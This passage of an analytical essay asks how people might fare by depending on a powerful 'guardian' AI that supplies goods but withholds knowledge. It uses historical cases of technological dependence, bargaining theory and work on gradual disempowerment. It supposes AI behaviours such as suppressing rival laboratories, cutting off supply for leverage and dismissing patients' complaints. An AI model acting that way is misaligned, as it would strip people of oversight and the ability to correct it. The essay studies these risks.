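Cuba's output fell by about a third within a few years. There were long power cuts, buses stopped for lack of fuel, and people ate much less. Roughly 50,000 Cubans developed nerve damage, often affecting their sight, which doctors linked largely to poor diet. Yet there was no mass starvation. The economy began to grow again in the mid-1990s but took about another decade to regain its former size.

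Estimates of the deaths from North Korea's famine range from a few hundred thousand to three million, in a country of a little over twenty million people. The range is wide because the government published little, and demographers have had to work from later censuses and interviews with refugees.

Part of the difference was what each country could do without the supply. Cuba is warm enough to grow food all year. Farmers replaced tractors with oxen, and people in the cities planted gardens. North Korea is cold and mountainous, and its farms needed electric irrigation pumps and large amounts of chemical fertiliser. As fuel and spare parts ran short, factories made less fertiliser and the pumps stopped. North Korea therefore had a lower F for food, even though its farms had seemed modern while the supply lasted.

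Politics may have mattered just as much. Cuba's government let farmers sell part of their harvest in open markets, welcomed tourists and allowed people to use dollars from relatives abroad. North Korea's government restricted travel and private trade, gave the army priority, and did not appeal widely for foreign aid until 1995. Food was already short there when severe floods in 1995 and 1996 ruined crops and stored grain. The United States tightened its embargo on Cuba, so the loss of Soviet trade cannot explain all of Cuba's hardship either. With only two countries that differed in so many ways, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

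The comparison does show that the same supplier's withdrawal can lead to very different death tolls. It also makes the guardian's failure look less dangerous than it might be, because both countries could still get goods from elsewhere. Cuba bought over a million bicycles from China, and foreign donors sent North Korea food. If the guardian stopped, there would be no unaffected country to send anything.

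### How far could people fall?

In the mildest outcome, people would lose the guardian's cures and machines but go back to ordinary hospitals and power stations, much as Cuban farmers went back to oxen. Fogbank suggests that people can recover a lost process within about a decade if everything around it works. This outcome therefore requires that most of the old economy is still running when the guardian fails, or that enough of its equipment and skilled workers remain for people to restart it before their stocks run out.

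If people could not restart the supply in time, they would face long hardship, with hunger, untreated illness and perhaps many deaths, followed by a slow recovery. Cuba and North Korea are direct evidence that this can happen, and that a government's choices can make it much worse. They are not evidence of how long the hardship would last worldwide, because people elsewhere already knew how to achieve a higher standard of living. Survivors of the guardian's failure might have to rediscover part of what their grandparents knew.

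Collapse without recovery is the least certain of the three. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as the permanent loss of the capacity needed for a viable human future, even if people remain alive. They don't require recovery to restore today's institutions or technologies, so people could recover without ever regaining the guardian's goods. None of the cases above fits this definition. The Tasmanians lived on their island for thousands of years with a simple set of tools, and Cuba and North Korea still exist.

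However, there are two reasons to take this outcome more seriously under a guardian than after an ordinary disaster. First, people who rebuilt science would eventually reach the dangerous discoveries the guardian had protected them from, and would have to face them without it. Second, the guardian might fail only in part. If its factories stopped but its machinery for suppressing rivals kept working, even a large, healthy population that was willing to learn could be unable to rebuild, because the guardian would shut down any laboratory that came close to replacing it.

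## Can a buyer of technology learn to make it?

People who relied on the guardian's goods might try to learn how to make them, as many poorer countries have tried with the machines and medicines they bought abroad. Development economists call a country technologically dependent when it uses foreign technology that it can't choose well, adapt to its own needs or reproduce. A country can import a lot without being dependent in this sense. Norway imports nearly all its cars, but Norwegians can compare dozens of makes, and plenty of Norwegian engineers know how a car works.

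Dependency theory grew up in Latin America after the Second World War. The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued around 1950 that industrial countries kept most of the gains from technical progress, while the countries that sold them raw materials got less and less in return. In 1970 the Brazilian economist Theotonio dos Santos described a newer form of dependence, in which poor countries had their own factories but needed machines and patents that foreign corporations controlled. Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto were less fatalistic, and thought that a dependent country could industrialise and that its domestic politics helped determine who gained.

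### Prices and contracts in the Andean countries

Much of this theory was too broad to test, but some researchers went through actual contracts and import prices. In 1969, Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru had founded a common market, the Andean Pact, and they wanted to know what local firms really paid for foreign technology. Royalties were only part of the price, because a licence often obliged the buyer to get its ingredients or parts from the same supplier. The economist who coordinated the studies, Vaitsos (1972), in *Considerations on Technological Requirements in Developing Countries*, measured the hidden part as "overpricing":

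100 × (price paid in the Andean country − price elsewhere) / price elsewhere.

Seventeen foreign-owned drug companies in Colombia paid a weighted average of 155 per cent more for ingredients than the price on other markets, so an ingredient that cost $100 elsewhere cost them $255. Colombian-owned companies overpaid by an average of 19 per cent. The foreign-owned companies' excess payments came to six times the royalties they paid and 24 times the profits they declared.

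The larger figure needs careful reading because a subsidiary that overpays its own parent company is moving profits abroad, which reduces the host country's tax revenue but is different from a bad bargain between strangers. The sample was also small, covering a quarter of the imports of about 40 per cent of the industry. The 19 per cent is probably a better guide to what an independent buyer lost. *Policies relating to technology of the countries of the Andean Pact* (1971), by the Junta del Acuerdo de Cartagena, the pact's governing board, reports that foreign-owned subsidiaries in the Colombian rubber industry overpaid by 40 per cent on average, while Colombian-owned firms did not overpay.

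The Junta also warned that the measure works only for standardised goods, such as rubber and certain chemicals, that somebody else also sells. Colombia's present tax code has a similar limitation. The OECD's *Colombia Transfer Pricing Country Profile* (2025) records that the code applies the arm's-length principle, under which affiliated companies should charge each other what independent companies would. People who got everything from the guardian would have no independent price to compare, so if it asked for something in return, they couldn't calculate whether they were giving too much.

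The contracts also restricted what buyers could do with the technology. Of the 409 contracts with information on exports, 317 banned them outright. In Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, more than two-thirds of the contracts with relevant information required the buyer to get materials or equipment from the supplier. In Bolivia, 11 of 35 contracts forbade the buyer to make or sell similar products, and 16 required secrecy even after the contract ended. Under the strictest terms, a firm that had spent years mastering a process could still be barred from using that experience to build its own product.

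Patents kept some firms from starting. Peru granted 4,872 patents in a range of industries between 1960 and 1970, and only 54 were registered as in use there. The Junta argued that foreign companies held the rest mainly to keep competitors out of markets they supplied from abroad.

Vaitsos gave one reason why even a competent buyer might accept such terms. To judge whether a technology is worth its price, a buyer needs information about it, but that information is often what is for sale. Buyers also searched too little. The Junta cites a study of petrochemicals which found that, by the time developing countries were likely to buy a process, its original producers sold only 1 per cent of the licences. Firms that had followed them into the market sold 52 per cent and engineering companies 47 per cent, so a buyer who spent time looking could have found other sellers.

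### What became of Decision 24

In December 1970 the pact adopted a common code, Decision 24. Every contract for foreign technology would need approval from a government agency, which would have to refuse contracts that forbade competing technologies or made the buyer hand over its own improvements. The second kind of clause discourages local research, since a firm has little reason to improve a process if the supplier gets the result. The code outlawed most export bans and committed governments to search the world market for alternatives. It also covered foreign ownership. A telegram in the FCO's *Andean group in Latin America* (1970), a file of the British foreign ministry, reported that existing foreign firms would have to sell 51 per cent of their shares to national investors within 15 years, or 20 years in Bolivia and Ecuador.

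Colombia had already shown that a government could get better terms than a single firm could. Between 1967 and June 1971, its Royalties Committee examined 395 contracts, rejected 61 and negotiated changes to the rest. It cut royalties by about 40 per cent, or $8 million a year, and in its later negotiations it removed every clause restricting exports. But the Junta admitted that some suppliers and buyers made "gentlemen's agreements" outside the contract, and that a parent company could still impose the same restrictions on its subsidiary without writing them down.

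The common front didn't last. Chile left the pact in 1976, which Sáez (2023) attributes to the clash between the military government's open-trade policy and the pact's own policy. *Since the Breakup* (Thornton, 1983) describes how the remaining members made the code more flexible. In 1987 they replaced it with Decision 220, which, according to *Foreign Investment* (Esquirol, 1988), effectively returned control of foreign investment to the national legislatures. In 1991 the Commission of the Cartagena Agreement's *Decision 291* turned most of the forbidden clauses into points that governments "may bear in mind", though it still ruled out export bans in all but special cases.

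It's hard to say how much Decision 24 achieved while it lasted. Grosse (1983), in *The Andean Foreign Investment Code's Impact on Multinational Enterprises*, concluded that it had "some significant influence" on what foreign companies did in the region, but that doesn't establish that local firms learned more. A government can quickly strike out a ban on exports, but as the Junta itself pointed out, the firm must still be able to make something that foreigners want to buy.

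### Who decides what is worth making?

Vaitsos was concerned with prices and terms, while the British economist Frances Stewart, in *Technology and Underdevelopment* (1977), was more concerned with the goods. Companies in rich countries design products for customers with high incomes, and they prefer methods that save labour because labour at home is expensive. A poor country that imports their products or factories may therefore get an elaborately packaged detergent when most families need cheap soap, or a factory with few jobs in a city where many people are unemployed. Local engineers could perhaps design something simpler, but a country that has only bought finished designs will have few engineers with practice in changing them.

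One objection to Stewart's argument is that poor customers often prefer the foreign product, and an economist is in no position to tell them to want something plainer. The argument also applies less to the guardian than to companies, which favour the rich because the rich can pay. An aligned AI could design a different water pump for every village, and might be willing to.

People's requests to the guardian would still depend on what they thought possible. Patients who knew no molecular biology could ask for a cure, but they couldn't tell whether the guardian had passed over a treatment with different side effects, or a slightly worse drug that a local factory could have made. An aligned guardian would presumably mention such options, at least where the knowledge was safe to share. But it would have to decide which ones were worth mentioning, and people would have no independent way to find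 the others.

### Why some buyers learn and others don't

Two firms can buy the same machine and learn very different amounts from it. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal attributed this difference to what the firms already know. Absorptive capacity is the skill and prior knowledge needed to understand and use technology from outside. A mechanic who has rebuilt fifty engines will notice what is new about the next one, which a beginner would miss. A firm's own research therefore produces discoveries and also helps the firm understand what others discover.

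Their model puts this in one line. The knowledge a firm gains is

z = M + γ(θS + T),

where M is the firm's own research, S is the research of other firms, θ is the share of S that leaks out or becomes public, and T is knowledge from universities and other sources outside the industry. Absorptive capacity is γ, a number between 0 and 1, and it rises with M.

Suppose that other firms produce 100 units of research, half of which becomes available (θ = 0.5), and that T is zero. A firm that does 2 units of research itself and can use a tenth of what is available (γ = 0.1) gains 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7 units. If it doubles its own research to 4, and this raises γ to 0.2, it gains 4 + 0.2 × 50 = 14. Of the 7 additional units, 5 come from the firm's greater ability to understand and use other firms' research.

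Under products-only supply, the guardian's research would make S enormous, but θ would be zero in any field it considered dangerous. In the example, the firm that doubled its research in such a field would gain only its own 4 units, however capable its staff were. If the guardian also banned research in that field, the firm would gain nothing.

Cohen and Levinthal add that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never return to it. Its staff no longer know enough to recognise a promising development, so they see no reason to start investing again. A society that had left its research to the guardian would face this problem as well as losing the skills it already had.

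### How Hyundai learned to design a car

South Korea is the best-known case of a country that went from assembling foreign designs to making its own. Hyundai Motor began in 1968 by assembling Ford Cortinas from imported parts, following Ford's instructions. Talks about a closer partnership with Ford later failed, and the government pressed carmakers to develop a Korean model. Hyundai then approached 26 firms in five countries for different pieces of the technology, according to Linsu Kim's *Imitation to Innovation* (1997). The styling came from Italdesign in Turin, the engine and gearbox from Mitsubishi in Japan, and much of the know-how for running the project from experienced British managers and engineers.

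Hyundai also made sure that its people learned from what it bought. It sent engineers to Turin to take part in the design work. By Kim's account, they shared a flat, wrote down what they had seen each day and went over their notes together each evening. The car, the Pony, went into production at the end of 1975.

The engine was harder. Mitsubishi wouldn't share its newest design, so in the 1980s Hyundai hired Ricardo, a British engineering consultancy, and set up its own research centre. The first prototype broke during its first test, and many later ones failed too. In 1991, after about seven years of work, Hyundai brought out an engine it had designed itself. Mitsubishi's refusal only delayed Hyundai, because another firm was willing to teach it and its engineers had by then worked on engines for years. Samsung had a similar experience with memory chips. Several large American and Japanese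 companies refused it a licence before Micron, a smaller American firm short of money, agreed to sell one in 1983.

Economists disagree about why Korean firms put so much effort into learning. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), Alice Amsden gave much of the credit to the government, which handed out cheap loans but demanded results in return, above all exports. A company that had to sell abroad couldn't survive for long on a product that only captive customers at home would accept. Other economists put more weight on schooling, high savings and stable economic policy, as did the World Bank's *The East Asian Miracle* (1993). Korea had all of these at once, so its history can't show which mattered most.

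Malaysia also bought car technology from Mitsubishi, but made much less progress with it. Its national carmaker, Proton, began in 1983 as a joint venture with Mitsubishi, and its first car, launched two years later, was an adapted Mitsubishi model. High tariffs protected Proton from competition at home, where it sold most of its cars, and it kept using Mitsubishi's engines and designs for many years. It had developed its own engine by 2004. But in 2017 its owner sold just under half of the company to the Chinese carmaker Geely, and Proton's next important car was an adapted Geely model.

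The comparison is imperfect because Malaysia started later, had less than half of South Korea's population, and also wanted Proton to bring more ethnic Malays into industry. Still, both companies had access to the same supplier's technology. They differed in how many other sources they sought to learn from and how hard they had to work to keep their customers. The guardian could in principle create similar pressure to work hard by setting people difficult exercises in safe fields, but it would be strange for the sole provider to also organise the competition.

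### The case for buying

Dependency theorists tended to underrate how much a country gains from foreign technology. Mary Amiti and Jozef Konings (2007) studied Indonesian factories during the 1990s, when the government was lowering tariffs. They found that cutting tariffs on inputs by ten percentage points raised productivity by about 12 per cent at firms that imported their inputs. Better foreign parts and materials evidently helped even firms that learned nothing about how to make them.

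Replacing imports with local production could also be very expensive. In Chile in the early 1960s, about twenty firms together assembled fewer than ten thousand cars a year, and buyers paid far more than the same cars cost abroad. The firms learned little, since each was too small to develop anything. Such policies lowered living standards in the name of independence, which is a reason to be wary of having people make everything they now buy.

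Chile's later history is also hard for dependency theory to explain. Thornton argued in 1983 that opening to foreign investors had taken away the country's control over its own development and made it dependent again. Yet Chile became one of the richest countries in Latin America, largely by selling copper, fruit and fish and buying its machinery from abroad. Many countries do well without making most of what they use.

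Not every purchase from the guardian is a loss. If it offers a cure for cancer, people should take the cure, whether or not they can copy it. But the Chileans who bought foreign machinery depended heavily on foreign technology as a whole and usually very little on any single company. People who argue for buying instead of making usually assume that buyers depend little on any one seller, which would not be true under the guardian.

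### Could people learn from the guardian's goods?

Firms such as Hyundai escaped dependence by learning from their suppliers and by choosing among them. Products-only supply is designed to prevent both, by keeping the knowledge secret and banning rivals. The companies that Vaitsos studied restricted learning to protect their profits, so a government could strike out the restrictive clauses without putting lives at risk. But a rule like Decision 24 that forced the guardian to allow competing technologies and local improvements would release the knowledge that the arrangement is meant to contain.

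A buyer might learn part of how a technology is made by studying the goods themselves. During the Second World War, the United States declined to supply the Soviet Union with its B-29 bomber. In 1944 several damaged B-29s landed in the Soviet far east, and Soviet engineers took one apart and measured the pieces. Their copy, the Tu-4, flew in 1947. They could copy the bomber because the Soviet Union already had a large aircraft industry, and it would have been of little use to a country without one.

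A guardian that wanted to keep its methods secret would have to seal its products, watch the people who opened them, or rely on designs too advanced for anyone to understand. All three would be easier if people knew little science. The absorptive capacity that would help people recover from a breakdown would also help a few of them extract dangerous knowledge from the products. This conflict between recovery and secrecy is much weaker for technologies such as bridges, water treatment and older medicines, where the guardian could teach freely and let companies compete.

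The guardian might also publish some of its secrets later. For instance, it might release the biology behind a drug once it had found a defence against the weapons that biology made possible. In the model, this would raise θ, the share of the guardian's research that reaches outsiders, but it would do little for people whose γ had fallen close to zero. They might need decades of training before they could use the research. To benefit, they would have to keep educating biologists during all the years when the guardian's drugs made them look unnecessary.

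## How much bargaining power would people keep?

Those biologists would also help people negotiate. If people can make a tolerable drug themselves, they can turn down a bad offer from whoever controls the guardian's drugs; otherwise, they may have to accept almost any terms. A fall in F, the standard of living people could sustain by themselves, could therefore leave them with worse terms every year, even if the deliveries never stop.

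### Dividing the gains from a deal

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash asked how two rational parties would divide a gain available only if they agree. Let V be the total to be divided, which people would keep all of if the provider asked for nothing. Without a deal, people have F, their outside option, and the provider has A. If people receive x under the deal, they gain x − F and the provider gains V − x − A.

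Nash proved that only one division meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, it treats parties in identical positions alike, and it doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's benefit. It also stays the same if someone rules out a division that the parties would not have chosen anyway. The division that meets all four is the one that makes the product of the two gains,

(x − F)(V − x − A),

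as large as possible. If an extra point is always worth the same to each party, the answer is

x = F + ½(V − F − A).

Each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of whatever is left.

Suppose V is 100 and the provider has nothing without a deal, so A is 0. If F is 60, there are 40 points left to share, and people get 60 + 20 = 80. If F falls to 20, they get 20 + 40 = 60, which is 20 points less, even though the goods are as good as before and every delivery still arrives. If F stays at 20 but the provider would have 50 without a deal, only 30 points are left to share, and people get 20 + 15 = 35.

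The equal split is probably optimistic. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, the parties take turns making offers, and the more patient one gets the larger share. An AI could wait for decades, but people who need insulin this month can't. The less able people are to hold out, the more their standard of living depends on F. If they got only a tenth of what was left to share, and A were 0, they would end up with 64 when F was 60 and with 28 when F was 20.

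A later result is more reassuring, but it fits this case less well. In 1986 Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky distinguished what a party lives on during a dispute from what it could get by walking out for good. A party can credibly threaten to walk out only if walking out would leave it better off than the deal on offer. If people could get F only by walking out, an F of 20 would be no worse for them than an F of 40 when the deal on offer was worth 50, because a threat to walk out would not be credible in either case. But people whose deliveries had stopped would have to live on F during the dispute, so Nash's formula describes their position better.

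### What would the provider need from people?

If a drug company fell out with all its customers, it would have unsold pills and no income. Its A would be close to zero, which is why even a monopolist has to offer terms that people can accept.

A self-sufficient AI, with its own mines, power stations and robot factories, could stop deliveries to people without losing anything it needed, and it would save the materials. It would still have a reason to make a deal if it wanted human company or cooperation, but hardly any if it wanted only energy and metal.

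A could also be high if a small group of people directed the AI. The group could keep its own deliveries going while cutting off everyone else, so a refusal by the rest of humanity would barely affect the group. The example with A at 50 fits this situation well.

People can sometimes improve their terms by lowering A instead of raising F. Workers do this by striking, and populations do it by threatening to revolt. Neither would be easy against a guardian, which would have no human workforce to walk out and would be strong enough to suppress rival AI systems.

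### Why early promises may not last

People could try to agree on good terms before they came to depend on the guardian. This plan is vulnerable to what economists call hold-up, in which a supplier demands better terms once the buyer has committed and can't easily leave. In the 1970s and 1980s, Oliver Williamson described how a buyer may start with many bidders and end with one supplier, because the buyer has adapted its equipment and training to that supplier's product. Armies face this problem when they buy spare parts from a single manufacturer.

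Suppose a town must spend 30 to refit its hospital for the guardian's machines, which would then be worth 50 to the town. For simplicity, assume that the guardian can make the machines at no cost and has no other use for them, and that the two sides split any gain equally. If they agree on a price before the refit, the gain is 20, so the town pays 10 for the machines and comes out 10 ahead. If they bargain after the refit, the town cannot recover the 30 it has spent. They then split the full 50, so the guardian can ask for 25, and the town ends up 5 worse off than if it had never started.

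A contract signed beforehand can't fully solve this, because no contract covers everything. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart start from this fact in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). Whoever owns an asset decides what happens to it in the cases the contract leaves open. They argue that ownership should usually go to the party whose investment matters most, since that party would otherwise fear hold-up and invest too little.

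Legal ownership of the guardian's factories would give people little protection. They would not know how to run the factories, and no court could enforce their rights against the most powerful entity in the world. Their ownership would matter only if the guardian chose to respect it, or if its designers had made sure it would.

A town that foresees hold-up can at least refuse to refit its hospital. The commitment to a guardian would be much harder to notice, because it would consist of thousands of separate decisions to close an old factory or choose a different career. One retiring chemist lowers F too little to notice and has no reason to think about humanity's negotiating position. Everyone is subject to the worse terms that follow, so people might give up far more bargaining power than any of them would have agreed to.

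### Power from the ability to stop trade

A supplier can gain power by being generous, as the economist Albert Hirschman explained in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). When two countries trade, each can threaten to stop, and the threat works better for the country that would lose less. The threat is stronger the more the other country gains from the trade and the longer it would need to find new partners or produce the goods itself.

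Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. Germany often paid more than the world price for farm products. By 1938 it was taking over half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of German trade. Ending the trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany. The trade also created supporters for Germany inside Bulgaria, since exporters who depended on German orders had good reason to oppose any policy that might annoy Berlin.

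The same reasoning applies to V − F, the amount people would lose in a stoppage. A guardian that doubled everyone's standard of living would increase its power over them, even if its only motive was kindness. Doctors and engineers who worked with its products might also become its most sincere defenders, as the Bulgarian exporters defended Germany.

Hirschman later criticised his own book. In *Beyond Asymmetry* (1978), he argued that a dependent country can partly escape its dependence because it pays more attention to the relationship than the large country does. The large country has many other concerns, so its officials may not notice or care when the small country gradually loosens the tie. This has helped some small states, but it would help less against a superintelligence, which could pay close attention to every village at once.

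### When one of two suppliers left

In the first half of the eighteenth century, Native American nations around the Great Lakes and in the Ohio valley bought guns, gunpowder, kettles and cloth from French and British traders. They could not make gunpowder, and guns and kettles were replacing bows and clay pots, so their F was probably falling. But they kept a good deal of bargaining power. A hunter who disliked the French price could take his furs to the British post at Oswego, on Lake Ontario, and French officials gave regular presents to keep the nations on their side.

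In 1760 Britain captured Montreal, and the French garrisons began to leave. Jeffery Amherst, the British commander in North America, thought of the presents given to Native nations as bribes. He cut them sharply and restricted the supply of powder and shot, partly because he thought nations short of ammunition could not fight. The shortage also made it hard for hunters to feed their families and to get the skins they traded for everything else.

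In the spring of 1763, warriors from several nations, including the Ottawa, Delaware, Shawnee and Seneca, attacked the British. They captured eight forts within about two months and besieged Detroit and Fort Pitt, but they ran short of gunpowder, and the French help they hoped for never came. Still, Britain replaced Amherst that autumn, and over the next few years its officials resumed giving presents and loosened restrictions on trade to make peace.

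These events fit the bargaining formula fairly well. When the French left, the nations had worse alternatives if Britain refused them, and the British terms soon got worse. The war then lowered Britain's A, because fighting on the frontier was expensive, and the terms improved. But bad terms were not inevitable once the second supplier was gone. Amherst was also trying to save money after a long war with France, and William Johnson, the official in charge of relations with the northern nations, had advised him against the cuts.

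Supplies were also only one cause of the war. Britain had kept forts that many people in the region expected it to abandon, and settlers were moving onto their land. The Delaware prophet Neolin had been urging his followers to give up European goods and return to older ways of living. He was, in effect, trying to raise F, but by then few hunters could do without gunpowder.

### What if nobody needs people's work?

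Britain wanted the nations' furs and feared their warriors, which gave the nations bargaining power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) considers what would happen to people without such leverage. It argues that governments, companies and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without human participation. As AI becomes a better worker, official, artist and even companion than people are, this need disappears. People could then gradually lose their influence, even if no AI plotted against them.

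Each loss would make the others worse. A government that no longer depended on income tax would have less reason to listen to voters, and voters who got their news and friendship from AI might find it harder to organise. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) praises the argument's less obvious point that, until now, a culture that left its members unable to work could not last long, because they needed to work to eat. If AI did the work, harmful ideas could spread without that limit.

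David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that if people's only income came from the state, they could get richer only by persuading it to give their group more. He suggested that many would become more or less full-time activists, and that they would have to compete with digital minds that seemed more deserving and cost far less to support.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the owners of advanced AI to the rulers of oil states. A ruler funded by taxes has a reason to build schools and roads because he needs productive subjects, while one funded by oil needs only a few drilling sites and a port. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large literature that links oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. Drago and Laine also quote the sociologist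 Miguel Centeno on nineteenth-century Peru, which earned so much from guano (bird droppings sold as fertiliser) that it abolished other taxes and put off building an effective administration.

But oil states turn out very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers provide welfare mainly when they fear being overthrown. If they are right, Omanis did well because their ruler had something to fear from them, and people under a guardian could not count on the same protection.

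Other researchers doubt that a general resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods, some back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. In the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader objected that Norway and the Congo, the standard examples of good and bad management, differ in too many other ways to show what good institutions achieve. Another reader thought that using AI for coups, propaganda and lobbying was a more urgent danger than a slow loss of people's economic value. Drago and Laine answered that coups and lobbying become easier once the economy no longer needs people.

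Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people would notice what was happening to them, disagree about what it meant, and organise. Their expectations alone could change events, as when depositors who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Workers and voters have often changed how societies used new machines, which supports his argument, but they usually did so while employers still needed workers and governments still needed votes. His argument is therefore strongest for the years before people come to depend on AI.

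Another reply is that people could own shares in AI companies, or live on taxes the state collected from those companies. This would work as long as somebody enforced the property rights and tax laws. Today's pensioners live on investments and taxes without working, and few are powerless, but they live among workers who expect to become pensioners, in states that depend on those workers.

A guardian would remove competition, one of the forces that both arguments rely on. A company that keeps its human staff may lose to one that replaces them, and a state that spends heavily on its citizens may fall behind one that spends the money on AI. A guardian would have no rivals, so it could support people who produced nothing without falling behind. Drago and Laine accept that a single dominant power would change the problem, but warn that it would create vast risks if its aims were wrong. People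 would then depend entirely on the guardian's aims, because nothing else could make it serve them.

### Would an aligned AI bargain at all?

If those aims are good, the bargaining formula may not apply. Nash assumed that each side wants as much as possible for itself. An aligned AI would count people's gains as its own, so it would have no reason to withhold part of V, and people would get the full 100 whether F was 60 or 20. Similarly, parents don't feed a baby less because it can't get food elsewhere. This argument is convincing about the AI's own demands, and it removes the most obvious reason to fear a monopoly.

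The people who control the provider would still be a danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends institutions that prevent extreme concentrations of power, and calls for spreading data centres and the supply of computer chips across democratic countries. A guardian AI that permits no rival undoes much of that spread. If it obeys a president, a board or a committee, they gain its bargaining power and may want more for themselves. Even a democratic majority might use its control over the supply of technology to pressure a minority.

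Bargaining power is also useful when everybody means well, because it helps to correct mistakes. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Complaints are often more effective when the organisation knows that the people making them could leave.

Suppose the guardian supplies an anxiety drug that also makes people less curious, and judges the drug by how calm users say they feel. It would count the drug as a success. A well-designed AI would listen to complaints, and that would be enough to correct most errors. But this guardian might treat the complaints as anxiety and recommend a higher dose. Patients who could get an older drug elsewhere could switch without convincing the guardian first, and the results would be evidence that did not depend on its mistaken measure.

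Chin and colleagues argue that people need a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention to stay in control, and must be able to change their goals as they go along. Patients without an alternative might sense the problem and decide to stop the drug, but they would have no acceptable way to act on that decision.

People could also use their leverage to force the guardian into mistakes. With enough pressure, they might make it release the knowledge it was built to contain, or switch off a safety measure whose purpose they did not understand. A high F is a fairly safe kind of leverage in this respect. As long as people can live on older and safer technology, it lets them refuse what the guardian offers without letting them dictate what it does.

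### Is a kind master enough?

Some philosophers would object to the arrangement even if the guardian never made a mistake and nobody misused it. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that humans, if lucky, might be kept as pets. Sparrow argues that a pet with a kind owner is still not free, because it can run around the house only as long as the owner allows it.

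He takes this idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition of political thought. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other could otherwise make. Power is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests and opinions of the people it affects. Domination therefore requires only the ability to interfere, so a master who never gives a slave an order still dominates the slave.

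On this view, laws can be compatible with freedom because citizens can contest them and, as a last resort, overthrow the government. Sparrow thinks people could neither contest a superintelligence's decisions nor overthrow it. It might consult them about everything and follow their wishes, but if it stopped, they could not make it resume. Pettit suggests testing for domination by asking whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects that people would fail this test with a superintelligence and would try to please it, as dogs try to please whoever feeds them.

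Designers might try to build an AI that could never want to harm people. Sparrow doubts that they could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a mind limited in this way would count as an agent. He also points out that making its motives permanent would be risky if its idea of people's interests was slightly wrong. He concludes that anyone who expects superintelligence should reconsider whether to pursue AI research at all.

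*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) gives the most direct reply to Sparrow's argument. Luck observes that every step applies equally well to a perfectly good God, whom people could not overthrow or look in the eye. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, a conclusion many people would find hard to believe. A God who can't want to do evil also seems to be a genuine agent, so Luck sees no reason why an AI that can't want to be unfriendly should not be one too.

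Luck then rejects the premise that people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to destroy or enslave every other intelligent species in the galaxy. An AI that could never act against human interests would let them. The future would plainly be better if the AI could step in, even though it would then dominate people. Luck suggests that people should want optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them for the right reasons. He compares this power with that of parents, which Anca Gheaus has defended by arguing that children could not get proper care or intimacy without it.

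Luck's answer rebuts the claim that domination is always worse than the alternative. It is less helpful to people deciding whether to create a guardian, because it applies only to an AI of the right kind, and Luck is not especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would be one. The comparison with parents is also limited, because good parents prepare their children to grow up and leave home, while under products-only supply people would become less able to manage alone over time.

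Sparrow's argument has a further difficulty if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, the people of a city could not contest a stranger's decision to destroy it. By Pettit's definition, each owner of such a bomb would dominate the whole city. A worldwide surveillance system strong enough to stop all of these owners might also dominate everyone. People might then have no option free of domination and would have to choose the one with the least.

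Pettit allows such comparisons because he holds that freedom from domination comes in degrees. People who could feed themselves and treat their illnesses tolerably well without the guardian still could not overthrow it. But if it used its control of the supply to influence how they lived, they could refuse and accept a lower standard of living, whereas people with an F near zero would have to obey or die.

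## What happens when an army depends on one supplier?

The American military is probably the world's most powerful customer. It has enormous budgets and can usually choose among several large companies, and the law sometimes lets it order a firm to deliver. Yet many of its weapons have only one supplier, often for decades, and it frequently gets poor terms.

This dependence usually begins with a real competition. In the late 1990s Boeing and Lockheed Martin each built prototypes of a new fighter aircraft, and in 2001 the Pentagon chose Lockheed's, which became the F-35. Before then, each company risked losing the contract if it asked for too much. Afterwards, Lockheed had the detailed drawings, the special tools, the test results and a workforce that gained experience with every aircraft, while Boeing's engineers moved on to other projects. A rival trying to build the F-35 ten years later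 would have had to recreate all of this, and the military would have had to test the rival's aircraft from the beginning. Lockheed had become the sole source, the only supplier able to deliver, which exposed the Pentagon to hold-up, where a supplier uses the buyer's dependence to demand better terms.

### Buying the right to use the drawings

Buyers can protect themselves by acquiring data rights, which are legal permission to use and share a product's technical information. An air force with broad rights can send the drawings of a fuel pump to five manufacturers and take the best offer. With narrow rights, it may be able to read the drawings but can't let another company make the pump from them.

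Under American rules, the government's rights to technical data depend mainly on who paid for development. If the government paid for everything, it can share the data with anyone. If the company shared the cost, for some years the government can use the data only for its own purposes, which include asking other firms for bids. If the company paid for everything, the government usually can't give manufacturing data to a competitor. Even when the government has the right to share drawings, it may not have copies because it never ordered them.

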